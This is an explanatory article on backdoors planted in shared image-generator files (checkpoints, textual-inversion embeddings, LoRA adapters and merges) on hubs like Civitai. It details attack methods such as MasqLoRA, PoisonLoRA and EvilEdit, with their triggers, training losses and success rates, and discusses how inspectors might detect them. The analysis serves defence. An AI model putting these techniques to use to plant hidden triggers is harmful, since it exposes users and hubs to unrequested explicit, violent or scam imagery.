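# Backdoored community checkpoints, LoRA adapters and model merges for image generators

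## Shared image-model files and what a backdoor in one is

An image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. If the generator is open, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX are well-known open generators. Hobbyists, artists and companies train such a *base model* further on their own pictures so that it draws a particular character or imitates a particular style. They upload the results to a *hub*, a website for exchanging model files, such as Civitai, Hugging Face or LibLib. Others download the files, combine them and often upload the combination.

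A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in such a file and that appears only under a hidden condition, the *trigger*. The file works as its publisher advertised unless the trigger is present, in which case the generator makes pictures of the attacker's choosing, which may be explicit or disturbing. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, made a harmless example. They used a few photographs of a Chow Chow to train a generator to draw that dog whenever the prompt contained "beautiful car". Prompts without the phrase still produced ordinary pictures.

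### The parts of an image generator

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it does most of its computation on a compressed version of the picture. Huang and colleagues divide it into three parts.

The *text encoder* splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number in a fixed dictionary, and then converts the tokens into vectors, written together as $c$. The *image autoencoder* has an encoder that compresses a picture $x$ into a small array $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds a close copy of $x$ from $z$. The *denoiser* is the network between these two components that turns noise into an image step by step, guided by $c$.

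Training the denoiser takes pictures with captions. For each pair, the training program compresses the picture to $z$, picks a random time step $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it for later steps. The denoiser receives the noisy array $z_t$, the step $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. The training program then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error of that prediction:

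$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, z, t, c}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise in it, and removes part of that noise. It repeats this for perhaps 30 steps, and then the decoder produces the visible image.

The training loss does not depend on whether a caption matches its picture, so the model learns a false pairing as readily as a true one. The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on false pairings, such as the caption "beautiful car" with photographs of a dog.

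The prompt influences the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each position in the unfinished picture yields a query vector, and each prompt token yields a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to set how much of each token's value to pass on, using the formula $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The matrices that produce keys and values from text are a small share of the denoiser, but editing them can change how a word affects the picture, and some attacks edit only these matrices.

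### What each kind of file changes

A *checkpoint* holds all the weights of a generator, so its maker can have altered any of the three parts. Hubs also use the word for files that hold only some of those weights. Civitai's *ClearPalette ANIMA* (2026), the page for an anime-style model with nothing suspicious about it, offers a 3.9-gigabyte file of the type "Checkpoint Merge". At two bytes per weight, the file holds about two billion weights, all of them in the denoiser. The page directs users to Hugging Face for the text encoder and the image autoencoder, so inspecting only the Civitai file leaves those two parts unchecked.

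DreamBooth is a training method that usually produces a checkpoint. The user supplies a few pictures of one subject with a prompt such as "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a rare string that will stand for this particular dog. According to Huang and colleagues, DreamBooth normally trains the denoiser and leaves the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. The dictionary gains no new entry, because the tokenizer splits "[V]" into three characters it already has. The denoiser learns to treat that combination in a new way.

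Textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged. It adds one token to the dictionary and adjusts that token's vector until the denoiser generates the desired subject. The resulting file, an *embedding*, holds one or a few such vectors, each of 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An embedding can only make the denoiser generate something it is already able to generate, and it has no effect if the new token is absent from the prompt.

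Most of the later discussion concerns the *adapter*, or LoRA file (for "low-rank adaptation"). An adapter contains changes to a base model's weight matrices, in a compact form, and the program adds them when it loads the file:

$$W' = W + s \cdot BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the base model's matrices, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The *scale* $s$ is a number the user sets when loading the adapter.

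The attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder are 768 by 768, so each has 589,824 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for one of them stores a $B$ of 768 by 8 and an $A$ of 8 by 768, which together have 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the original. $A$ reduces the 768 numbers coming into the layer to eight, and $B$ spreads those eight back out to 768, so the adapter can respond to only eight independent features of its input at that layer. This is often plenty for a drawing style or a character, and it can also be enough for a style plus a hidden behavior.

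Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Customization under Fire* that adapter files are usually 2 to 200 megabytes and that the scale usually ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the adapter has no effect. At 0.5 every matrix receives half the change, but the picture may not change by half because later layers do not respond in proportion. Publishers on Civitai recommend a scale for each adapter and list one or more words that call up its subject or style. Hubs call these "trigger words", which can be confused with the trigger of a backdoor. Here, *activation word* means the advertised word, and *trigger* always means the hidden condition.

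### How people find, load and combine files

Hugging Face hosts models for all purposes and looks like a site for programmers. Civitai concentrates on image generation, and *CivitAI*, an entry in the university wiki CTPwiki, compares it to the art-portfolio site DeviantArt. The comparison helps explain how people choose models. According to Chen and colleagues, users go by preview pictures, descriptions and community ratings, and have no practical way to examine what the weights do. The publisher supplies the pictures and descriptions.

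The ClearPalette page lists the file's format, base model and licence, along with the publisher's recommended settings and prompts. It also gives a short hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that lets a user confirm that two copies match. This version had no reviews on the day of publication, 10 October 2026. Downloaders can use the file in a program such as ComfyUI, which runs image generators on a home computer. They put the file in the proper folder, select it in the program and type a prompt. Other users skip the download and use a hub's own online generator.

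People combine files in two ways. *Stacking* means loading several adapters at once, so that a matrix $W$ becomes $W + s_1B_1A_1 + s_2B_2A_2 + \cdots$ while they stay loaded. M3st3rJ4k3l's *FLUX.2 Klein Multi LoRA V2*, a web application on Hugging Face, lets a visitor select any number of styles from a list and stacks their adapters automatically. *Merging* means permanently combining the weights of several checkpoints or adapters and saving the result as a new file, in which the originals are no longer separate.

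Merges go into further merges. ClearPalette's publisher credits five checkpoints and two adapters as ingredients. Civitai's *SugarPalette ANIMA* (2026), a September merge by the same publisher, uses four checkpoints, one of which is an earlier version of ClearPalette. The two merges also share one checkpoint and both adapters. These lists are the files' *lineage*, the record of what a model was made from, and the publisher provided them voluntarily and in detail. If a shared ingredient had a backdoor, both merges might have inherited it, and so might anything that strangers later made from them.

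Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, a total that includes language models and every other type. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A backdoor in a typical upload would therefore reach almost nobody, but it could reach many users if it were in a popular file or an ingredient of a popular merge.

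In its transparency report for 2024, Civitai counted 320,300 published resources, 291.4 million downloads and 445,600 adapters trained with its online tool. RunPod, a company that rents Civitai the processors for this training, quotes a Civitai engineer giving a much larger figure of 868,069 adapters trained by users in one month. RunPod's *LoRAs* index dates the post with this quote to 8 May 2025, so the month was probably April.

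That is nearly twice the total for all of 2024. Rapid growth may explain the increase, but the two totals may also count different things. Training tools commonly save several intermediate versions of each adapter, and RunPod mentions three preview images for every adapter in its total, which would be consistent with counting each saved version separately. Either way, the figure is for adapters trained, many of which may never have left their makers' accounts.

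### Three hazards that people confuse

Some models are made to generate explicit images, and their publishers say so. A trending entry on Hugging Face's October list, a version of the Qwen-Image generator with 2.18 million downloads, had "Uncensored" in its name, so nobody who downloads it is being deceived. Any harm from such models usually falls on people who never downloaded or used them.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users copied more than 5,000 models of real people's likenesses to Hugging Face after Civitai banned such models. 404 Media had earlier shown that people were using Civitai to create nonconsensual pornography. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in explicit content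 and deepfakes, aimed particularly at women. Searching these models for backdoors would not help the victims, because the models' purpose is not hidden.

Model files can also carry malicious code, a separate danger that has little to do with images. A file in the older *pickle* format can run a program as soon as someone opens it. This can harm the person who opened the file and anyone whose passwords or data are accessible from that computer. The *safetensors* format, which both Palette merges use, prevents this attack by storing only numbers and metadata.

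Protection against malicious code in a model file does not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the values of the weights. A backdoored adapter's weights are valid, so the file opens normally and a virus scanner has no foreign program to find. The harm appears later, in the generated images, and who suffers it depends on who knows the trigger.

Chen and colleagues built both variants. In one, the trigger is a word that ordinary users already type, so a prompt containing "sportswear" produces clothing with a Nike logo. If the target were an explicit image instead, it would harm the user who did not ask for it and anyone else looking at the screen. In the other variant, the trigger is a secret phrase, and an ordinary user may never see anything wrong. This variant harms the hub or online service that runs the file, because anyone with the phrase can make it produce images that its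 rules forbid. It also harms honest publishers who have merged the file into their own work. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker's motive might be to sell the phrase, but they did not observe this. A trigger can also be a second file instead of a phrase, in which case the backdoor activates only when a user loads the two files together.

One file can pose more than one of these hazards. An openly explicit checkpoint in pickle format might also contain malicious code and a backdoor, and removing one hazard would not remove the others.

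### Two rates that describe a backdoor

The *attack success rate* is the share of images made with the trigger that show the attacker's target. The *accidental activation rate* is the share of images made without the trigger that show the target. Suppose a tester has an adapter trained to draw a cat when the prompt contains "cool car". The tester makes 200 images with the phrase, and 184 show a cat, so the attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The tester then makes 500 images from prompts that mention neither the phrase nor a cat, and three show a cat, so the accidental activation rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and an accidental activation rate close to zero, since unexpected cats would make users suspicious.

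Both rates depend on the prompts. With one of the style adapters that Chen and colleagues altered, the target, bloody imagery, appeared in 98% of images when the prompt contained the trigger but not the adapter's activation word, and in 28.4% when it contained both. They also compared each altered adapter with a clean one, which is necessary because some targets appear even without a backdoor. Clean adapters produced the brand logo in 4% of images when the prompt contained the supposed trigger.

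It takes many images to establish that an accidental rate is low. Chen and colleagues report rates between 0% and 4% on plain prompts, and up to 6% when the prompt included the activation word. They say they used 500 images per setting, but the accidental rates in their main results are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50. A file with a true rate of 6% would produce no accidental targets in 50 images about one time in twenty, so a 0% result from a sample that small would be weaker evidence of stealth than it appears.

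Somebody also has to decide whether the target appears in each of thousands of images. Chen and colleagues gave most of this work to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images as well as text. People then carefully relabelled the images in which GPT-4o had found no target and skimmed the rest. Chen and colleagues also checked the automatic judging, which also used the nudity detector NudeNet, against human labels on 500 images. It found about 99% of the bloody images and 96% of the brand logos, but only 86% of the sexual images.

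So an automatic count of explicit targets is likely to be too low unless someone rechecks it. If the judge missed cats at that rate in the example above, it would count about 158 of the 184, and the tester would report a success rate of 79% instead of 92%. It would also miss some of the accidental images, which would make the file look cleaner than it is.

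## Backdoors made with textual inversion and DreamBooth

Textual inversion and DreamBooth both accept pictures unrelated to the phrase they accompany, so an attacker can plant a backdoor with the ordinary training programs. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the phrase "[V] dog" accompanies photographs of a pink backpack, and the trained generator draws the backpack when a prompt contains that phrase. The attacker then publishes the model on a hub without knowing what its users will type.

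Textual inversion stores the new association in the text encoder's dictionary, and DreamBooth stores it in the denoiser. Where it is stored affects how reliably the backdoor works, how much it disturbs the model's other behavior and what an inspector can find.

### Textual inversion: a new dictionary entry

Textual inversion doesn't change the denoiser, so the generator processes a prompt without the new dictionary entry just as a clean generator would. The backdoor target should therefore appear by accident no more often than it does with the clean model. However, the attacker can choose only targets that the base model can already draw.

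The new entry can consist of everyday words. Huang and colleagues registered "beautiful car" as a single entry, so the tokenizer treats the phrase as one word with its own vector, while "beautiful" and "car" keep their ordinary vectors. A tester who types "beautiful red car" will not activate the backdoor. The entry has to exist in the dictionary on the user's computer, and it arrives either in a complete model whose dictionary the attacker has extended or as an embedding that the user's program loads under that name.

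Some phrases hide the backdoor better than others. When Huang and colleagues taught the made-up word "[V]" to mean a particular can, "[V] car" produced cars with the can's surface texture, which a user might notice. Longer phrases affected other prompts less. After the researchers taught "[V] dog" to mean the can, "[V] can" did not produce that can, and ordinary dogs and cans looked normal. The three-word phrase "small nice cat", which produced a toy duck, also worked. These comparisons are based on sample pictures, not counts.

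### DreamBooth: old words with a second meaning

DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, which already draws a car for any prompt containing "car". Training it on a few photographs of a dog pushes it to draw a dog for the same prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that the two meanings then compete, so the prompt produces a dog in some images and a car in others.

DreamBooth retraining also affects related prompts. When the trigger was "[V] car", the rare "[V]" took on most of the new meaning, and the sample pictures still showed ordinary cars for "car". When the trigger was "beautiful car", both "beautiful" and "car" changed meaning even when used separately. Textual inversion therefore works much better for an attacker who wants a natural-sounding trigger.

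### How often each kind worked

Huang and colleagues used four to six photographs of each target object and generated 100 images per prompt. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to classify each image as closer to the trigger's ordinary meaning, such as a car, or to the target's, such as a dog. This test is generous because any dog counts as a success, even if it looks nothing like the attacker's dog, and an image showing neither a car nor a dog is still classified as one of them.

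The targets were 15 household objects, toys and animals, each tested with the triggers "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". Textual inversion succeeded in 93% to 100% of images, averaging 99.3% overall. DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%. Averaging its published results gives 85% for "[V] car" and 99% for "[V] fridge".

The attack that scored 99% for "[V] fridge" also left the models almost unable to generate ordinary fridges. When Huang and colleagues asked five of these models for a fridge without "[V]", CLIP recognised one in at most 2% of the images, compared with 94% for the clean generator. Across ten DreamBooth models, the average recognition rate for seven everyday objects lay between 6% and 43%, so the attack had severely damaged the generator. The published figures do not separate images that showed the target from images that were just bad, so they give no accidental activation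 rate. The ten textual-inversion models still produced recognisable objects in 99% to 100% of images.

Another experiment used six training pictures and varied how many showed the target dog, with ordinary cars or fridges making up the rest. With one or two pictures of the dog, neither method succeeded in more than 2% of images. With three, textual inversion reached 75% for "[V] car" and 49% for "[V] fridge", and with five it reached 98% and 99%. DreamBooth with "[V] car" reached only 15% with five and rose to 77% when all six pictures showed the dog. One stray picture in an honest publisher's small training set is thus unlikely to create a strong backdoor by accident.

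Huang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an artist's harmless prompt produces a naked person, but they did not test a sexually explicit target. The most sensitive target they showed was Donald Trump's face, triggered by an ordinary two-word phrase, and they gave no success rate for it. Textual inversion could probably produce nudity on any base model able to draw it. For both methods, however, any claim about nudity extrapolates from results with backpacks, and the success rates could differ.

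### Earlier attacks on whole checkpoints

Huang and colleagues' attack is one of several from 2022 to 2024 that altered the generator itself. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, retrained the text encoder. The trigger was a lookalike letter from another alphabet, and the altered encoder treated a prompt containing it as a different prompt.

Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced BadT2I in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. The attack trains the denoiser on altered pairs of captions and images. Different versions stamp a small patch on the image, swap one object for another, or change the style.

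EvilEdit (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses no training images. It calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers so that the trigger phrase produces the keys and values that the target phrase originally produced.

Researchers now use these attacks mainly as baselines for newer ones. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoored adapters, argues that the older attacks have limited practical use because they all require users to download a compromised base model. This objection is weaker on Civitai, where people routinely download and merge whole checkpoints of several gigabytes.

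### Why the retests disagree

For their comparison, Lyu and colleagues ran three of the older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trigger was "cool car", and the targets were a cat, a dog and a plane. They generated 5,000 images per target and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each image contained the target. *LoRango* (2026), a paper about a backdoor split between two adapters, includes a similar comparison on SDXL with 3,000 images per method and the same judge. Earlier than both, Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *BackdoorDM* (2025). The task was to turn dogs into cats, and GPT-4o judged the results.

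| Attack | Lin and colleagues, SD 1.5 | Lyu and colleagues, SD 1.5 | *LoRango*, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 75.2% | 54.1% |
| Personalization | 88.7% (textual inversion), 51.3% (DreamBooth) | 82.5% (probably DreamBooth) | 89.6% (method unclear) |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 98.3% | 73.2% |

EvilEdit's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ by 37 points between Lin and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, more than the 25 points between the two base models. Something other than the base model can therefore change these results substantially, so the two 2026 columns are weak evidence that SDXL resists EvilEdit better and personalization worse.

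The prompts are one likely cause. Lyu and colleagues used a single short prompt, "a photo of a cool car", while Lin and colleagues used captions of everyday photographs from MS-COCO, which mention other objects and settings. An edit that works on the short prompt may work less well when the trigger is one detail among several.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Lin and colleagues also scored their images with a conventional image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, EvilEdit's success rate was 37.1% instead of 61.1%, and textual inversion's was 76.3% instead of 88.7%. The two 2026 papers use the same judge, so the choice of judge cannot explain the gap between their results.

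The word "personalization" also covers two different attacks, textual inversion and DreamBooth. Lyu and colleagues list 860 million changed weights for their personalization attack, the same number as for BadT2I, which retrains the whole denoiser. Textual inversion would change only an embedding, which is 768 numbers or a small multiple of that. Their 82.5% is therefore almost certainly a DreamBooth result, and it does not contradict the 99.3% that Huang and colleagues found for textual inversion. *LoRango* lists 768 million weights, which matches neither a single embedding nor SDXL's denoiser of 2.57 billion, so its 89.6% could come from either method.

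EvilEdit probably did worse on SDXL partly because it had to be adapted to that model. SDXL has two text encoders where Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one, and Lyu and colleagues describe EvilEdit as hard to adapt to other models. For EvilEdit, *LoRango* lists all 2.57 billion denoiser weights, whereas Lyu and colleagues list 19.2 million, about 2% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's smaller denoiser. The two teams either counted differently or ran different versions. *LoRango* also warns that its comparison methods use different kinds of trigger. Both 2026 papers promote their own attacks, so the researchers had little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

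BadT2I ranks last in all three columns, but the order of the other attacks changes. Its poor results may be specific to swapping objects. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 99.6% of images when the target was a corner patch and in 91.3% when the target was a black-and-white style. They suggest that a target is easier to plant when it does not conflict with the rest of the prompt.

Their results also support Huang and colleagues' contrast between the two personalization methods. On ordinary prompts, images from the DreamBooth model contained 71% of the details specified, compared with 83% to 84% for the other four attacks. This damage is far milder than the collapse that Huang and colleagues measured. With textual inversion, images from ordinary prompts were almost identical to the clean model's, as expected from the mechanism.

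It preserved only 30% of the prompt's other details when the trigger was present, compared with 85% for EvilEdit. A user who asked for a dog on a beach might get a cat and no beach, which is easier to notice than a change of animal alone.

### Embeddings that contain a backdoor

In Huang and colleagues' attack, the embedding's own name is the trigger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, instead put the backdoor inside the embedding, which generates images of its advertised subject unless the prompt also contains a second word. They meant this as a protection, so that someone who publishes an embedding of a building or a person can choose words, such as "naked" or "on fire", that make it produce an unrelated picture.

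The full version of the work, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, describes the training as a sum of two errors:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \left[ L(x, y(v)) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y(v) \oplus w_i) \right]$$

Here $v^*$ is the trained embedding vector, and $L$ is the usual error in predicting noise. The first term trains $v$ to produce the advertised subject $x$ from ordinary captions $y(v)$. The sum trains it to produce a substitute picture $x_i$ whenever a caption also contains the forbidden word $w_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this blocking. In one example, an embedding of the Eiffel Tower normally produces the tower, but produces a red teapot when someone asks for the tower on fire.

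A hundred people judged the results. When prompts asked for sexual material, the protected embeddings avoided it in 100% of images on an early latent diffusion model and in 97% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ordinary embeddings avoided it in 8% and 47%, respectively. Across all four kinds of forbidden content (sexual material, deception, illegal activity and shocking scenes), the avoidance rates were 95% to 100% for protected embeddings and 2% to 47% for ordinary ones.

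These figures measure how often an image failed to match the forbidden prompt, not how often the attack succeeded. An image of a clothed person therefore counted as protected, as did one of a teapot. Given the 47%, the method accounts for only about half of its result on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The blocking has limits. The publisher must choose which words to block, although close synonyms often trigger the blocking too. A single vector can hold only a little information, and when Wu and colleagues blocked three groups of words at once, some substitute pictures blended together, including an alarm clock shaped like a teapot. They also found that some harmless prompts were blocked. The publisher must add the protection during training, using the original pictures, so a hub cannot add it to an embedding that someone has already uploaded. It protects only that embedding's subject, because the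 base model can still draw everything it could before.

The same training would also work with the roles reversed, which is a worry for inspectors. An embedding could produce a popular character as advertised, then switch to an unwanted picture when an ordinary word appears next to the embedding's name. Wu and colleagues did not test an explicit target, since they used explicit words as triggers and reported harmless substitutes such as a teapot. They did show that one short vector can hold both a working subject and a hidden condition.

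Switching to another checkpoint may not stop the blocking. It still worked in 98% of images on Openjourney, a checkpoint fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in 96% on a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on explicit pictures.

Feng et al. (2025), in *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*, instead hide a watermark in an embedding, and a decoder can recover it from images made with that embedding. An embedding can thus hold more than its advertised subject, for good or bad purposes.

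### What an inspector can read from the files

An embedding is small enough to examine completely. The length of its vectors indicates the base model, with 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,024 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wu and colleagues report that a typical file for 1.5 is around 30 kilobytes. At four bytes per number, a vector takes about 3 kilobytes, so the file has room for roughly ten vectors.

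The inspector can also see the name under which the program will register the new word. An everyday phrase such as "beautiful car" is a good reason to reject the file, since an honest publisher wants a name that nobody types by accident. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the name is the whole trigger, so a few images made with it will expose the target. That test can miss a backdoor like Wu and colleagues', which is triggered by neighbouring words, because the inspector cannot read those words from the vector.

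If the new entry comes inside a complete model, the inspector has to find it first. The dictionaries of well-known base models are public, so an inspector who knows the base model can compare the two dictionaries and list every addition in moments. The comparison should include the vectors of the old entries, in case somebody has overwritten one. Huang and colleagues considered the new entry difficult to find because a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the user does not know which are new.

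A DreamBooth checkpoint passes this comparison because its dictionary is unchanged. The backdoor is spread across the denoiser's hundreds of millions of weights, which benign fine-tuning also changes. Subtracting the base model's weights from the checkpoint's confirms that somebody retrained the model, which the publisher has usually announced, but doesn't reveal the trigger phrases.

EvilEdit could leave a clearer pattern, with changes only in the key and value matrices, as long as nobody has trained or merged the model since. To check for a DreamBooth backdoor, the inspector has to generate images. A checkpoint that can no longer generate a plain fridge is suspicious, although careless training with no malicious intent can cause the same damage.

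## Backdoors in LoRA adapters

A backdoored LoRA adapter is easier to spread than a backdoored checkpoint because people can load it on top of a compatible checkpoint they already use instead of replacing their whole generator. Adapters are also shared more often than full checkpoints. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face count from June 2026 in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based.

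The simplest attack on an adapter, training it on pictures with false captions as with a checkpoint, mostly fails. Lyu and colleagues trained ordinary adapters on sets of pictures in which 70% had accurate captions, such as "car" for a car, and 30% showed a target (a cat, a dog or a plane) with the caption "cool car". The prompt "a photo of a cool car" then produced the target in only 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

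### Why mixing in bad pictures mostly fails

The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors, since the phrases mean nearly the same thing. Call the vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$. (This is a simplification, because each phrase really has one vector per token.) At each layer it changes, an adapter adds $BAh$ to the output, so the most it can do to separate the two phrases there is

$$BAh_2 - BAh_1 = BA(h_2 - h_1)$$

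Suppose the vectors for "cool car" and "car" both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.98. Their difference then has length 0.2. To add a change of size 1 for "cool car" and nothing for "car", the adapter has to multiply that small difference by five without responding to the much larger part that the vectors share. Training on a mix of car and cat pictures makes this harder, because every car picture pushes the weights towards drawing a car in response to the shared part, and every cat picture pushes them towards drawing a cat. Lyu and colleagues call this "semantic conflict" and compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which keeps broad, smooth changes and removes sharp local ones.

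Research on language models gives some support to the idea that low-rank training resists backdoors. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed a mathematical model of very wide networks and found that low-rank training is less sensitive than full training to the examples that plant a backdoor. The advantage disappears when the rank reaches the full size of the matrix and the starting weights have a suitable spread. Low-rank training was also more resistant to backdoors in their experiments. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data reliably backdoors language-model adapters, so low rank at most makes the attack harder.

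Limited adapter capacity also cannot be the cause. In principle, one row of $A$ and one column of $B$ are enough to respond to $h_2 - h_1$ and ignore $h_1$, and Lyu and colleagues' successful attack, described below, is itself a low-rank adapter. But ordinary training on mixed pictures doesn't produce such weights.

The closeness of the two phrases cannot be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues tried plain poisoning with secret strings that resemble no ordinary concept, and it did no better, with 0% of images bloody and about 1% sexual. They blame the low rank together with the small dataset of 50 training pictures, ten of them poisoned. They also adapted several published attacks to adapters. Huang and colleagues' personalization attack, which worked well as textual inversion, had a success rate of at most 3.2% as an adapter. The best of the others reached 7.4%, for a Nike logo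 meant to appear when the prompt contained "sportswear".

Even that 7.4% may not be caused by the attack. DreamShaper, the popular checkpoint that Chen and colleagues used as their base, drew the logo for "sportswear" in 13.8% of images with no adapter loaded, and in 4.4% to 11% with various clean adapters. A few mislabelled pictures in an adapter's training set are therefore unlikely to create a working backdoor by accident, and a reliable backdoor suggests that its maker intended it.

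### MasqLoRA: a phrase that becomes another name for the target

Lyu and colleagues presented their own attack, MasqLoRA, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It avoids the conflict by changing the text encoder as well as the denoiser. With the adapter loaded, the text encoder turns "cool car" into a vector close to the one the clean model produces for "cat". The denoiser can already draw a cat from that vector, so it has much less to learn.

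An extra training term, called a contrastive loss, moves the vector:

$$L_{\text{con}} = (1 - s_p)^2 + (1 + s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the cosine similarities between the trigger's vector and the clean model's vectors for "cat" and "car", respectively. Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The first term shrinks as the trigger's vector approaches the one for "cat", and the second shrinks as it moves away from the one for "car".

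Both terms can reach zero only if the vectors for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions, which those of related nouns do not. If their similarity were 0.5, a trigger vector lying exactly on "cat" would still have a loss of $(1 + 0.5)^2 = 2.25$, and moving it further from "car" would reduce the loss. Minimizing these terms alone would therefore push the trigger vector past "cat", though the ordinary loss on the cat pictures presumably limits this. When Lyu and colleagues gave the contrastive term too much weight, prompts for a plain "car" also began to produce cats. The success rate was low again when they removed the term, which is the best evidence that the attack works by moving the text vector.

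The second change concerns the denoiser. The early steps of image generation settle the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail. MasqLoRA therefore multiplies the error on each poisoned picture by

$$w(t) = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $t$ is close to $T$ when the picture is still almost pure noise. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on getting the cat's outline right at the start. Lyu and colleagues found that this mainly made the cats clearer, with a smaller and indirect effect on how often they appeared.

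The finished adapters produced the target in 99.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged across the cat, the dog and the plane. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 version has 28 million weights, compared with 11 million for the clean adapter. At two bytes per weight, the backdoored file is 56 megabytes, which is an ordinary size for an adapter, so file size doesn't reveal the backdoor.

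A second experiment, also on Stable Diffusion 1.5, used adapters that imitate a style. It paired six styles, such as oil painting and pixel art, with six kinds of target content: nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm. The trigger was an everyday phrase of the kind people add to prompts out of habit, so a user could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed. The phrase produced the target content 81% of the time on average, with rates from 75.1% to 88.1% across the 36 combinations. That average is well below the rate for cats.

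Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the backdoor activates by accident. They generated 5,000 images per target from the prompt "a photo of a car" and scored them for quality and for how well they matched the prompt, but did not count how many showed cats. The average match score was 31.42 for the backdoored adapter and 32.36 for the clean one. This small drop makes frequent accidental activation unlikely, but a few images in every hundred could still have shown cats.

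### PoisonLoRA: a copied style or a secret string

Chen and colleagues published two attacks, which they call PoisonLoRA, at the computer-security conference CCS 2026. The attacks work differently and harm different people.

The first, *concept hijacking*, begins with somebody else's popular adapter. The attacker uses it to generate a small set of pictures, then copies its style by training a new adapter to predict the same noise as the original on those pictures. The training set also contains versions of the same pictures with something added, such as a Nike logo, and with a common word in their captions. About 15 pictures were enough. The attacker then only has to publish the file, because ordinary users trigger the backdoor when they type the common word. Their pictures would contain an unrequested logo in one test and a scam web address in the other.

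The second attack, *task injection*, uses no images. The attacker edits a finished adapter's changes to the cross-attention key and value matrices so that a secret string produces nearly the same keys and values as a word for forbidden content. The denoiser then responds as if the prompt contained that word. The calculation also keeps the outputs for ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. The attack resembles EvilEdit, but the edit stays inside the adapter. On one adapter it took 17 seconds, whereas training a clean adapter took almost five minutes.

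The attack mainly harms the hub or online service that runs the file for the public, and poses little risk to someone who uses it alone at home. The method can only produce content that the base model is already able to draw, because the string reuses the model's response to an existing word.

Chen and colleagues tested each target on five popular adapters made for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Target | Who types the trigger | Attack success rate | Accidental rate, plain prompts | Accidental rate, with activation word |
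|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam web address | ordinary user | 86.4–97.8% | 0% | 2% |
| Nike logo | ordinary user | 91.2–96.4% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Sexual images | holder of the secret string | 84.8–99.2% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Bloody images | holder of the secret string | 90–100% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates in the first two rows come from prompts that also contained the adapter's activation word, since people normally use a style adapter that way. The rates in the last two rows come from prompts with the secret string but without the activation word. With one adapter, the web address appeared in 97.8% of images when the activation word was present and in 10.8% when it was missing. The secret strings often worked less well when the activation word was also present. A tester who tries suspicious words only with the activation word, or only without it, could easily miss a backdoor.

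Each accidental rate is the altered adapter's rate minus the clean adapter's. Some of the same paper's other tests have rates of −2% or −4%, meaning the target appeared less often with the altered adapter than with the clean one. A backdoor cannot really make a logo rarer on ordinary prompts, so those negative values are noise, and a positive rate of 2% or 4% could be noise too.

### Scale and rank

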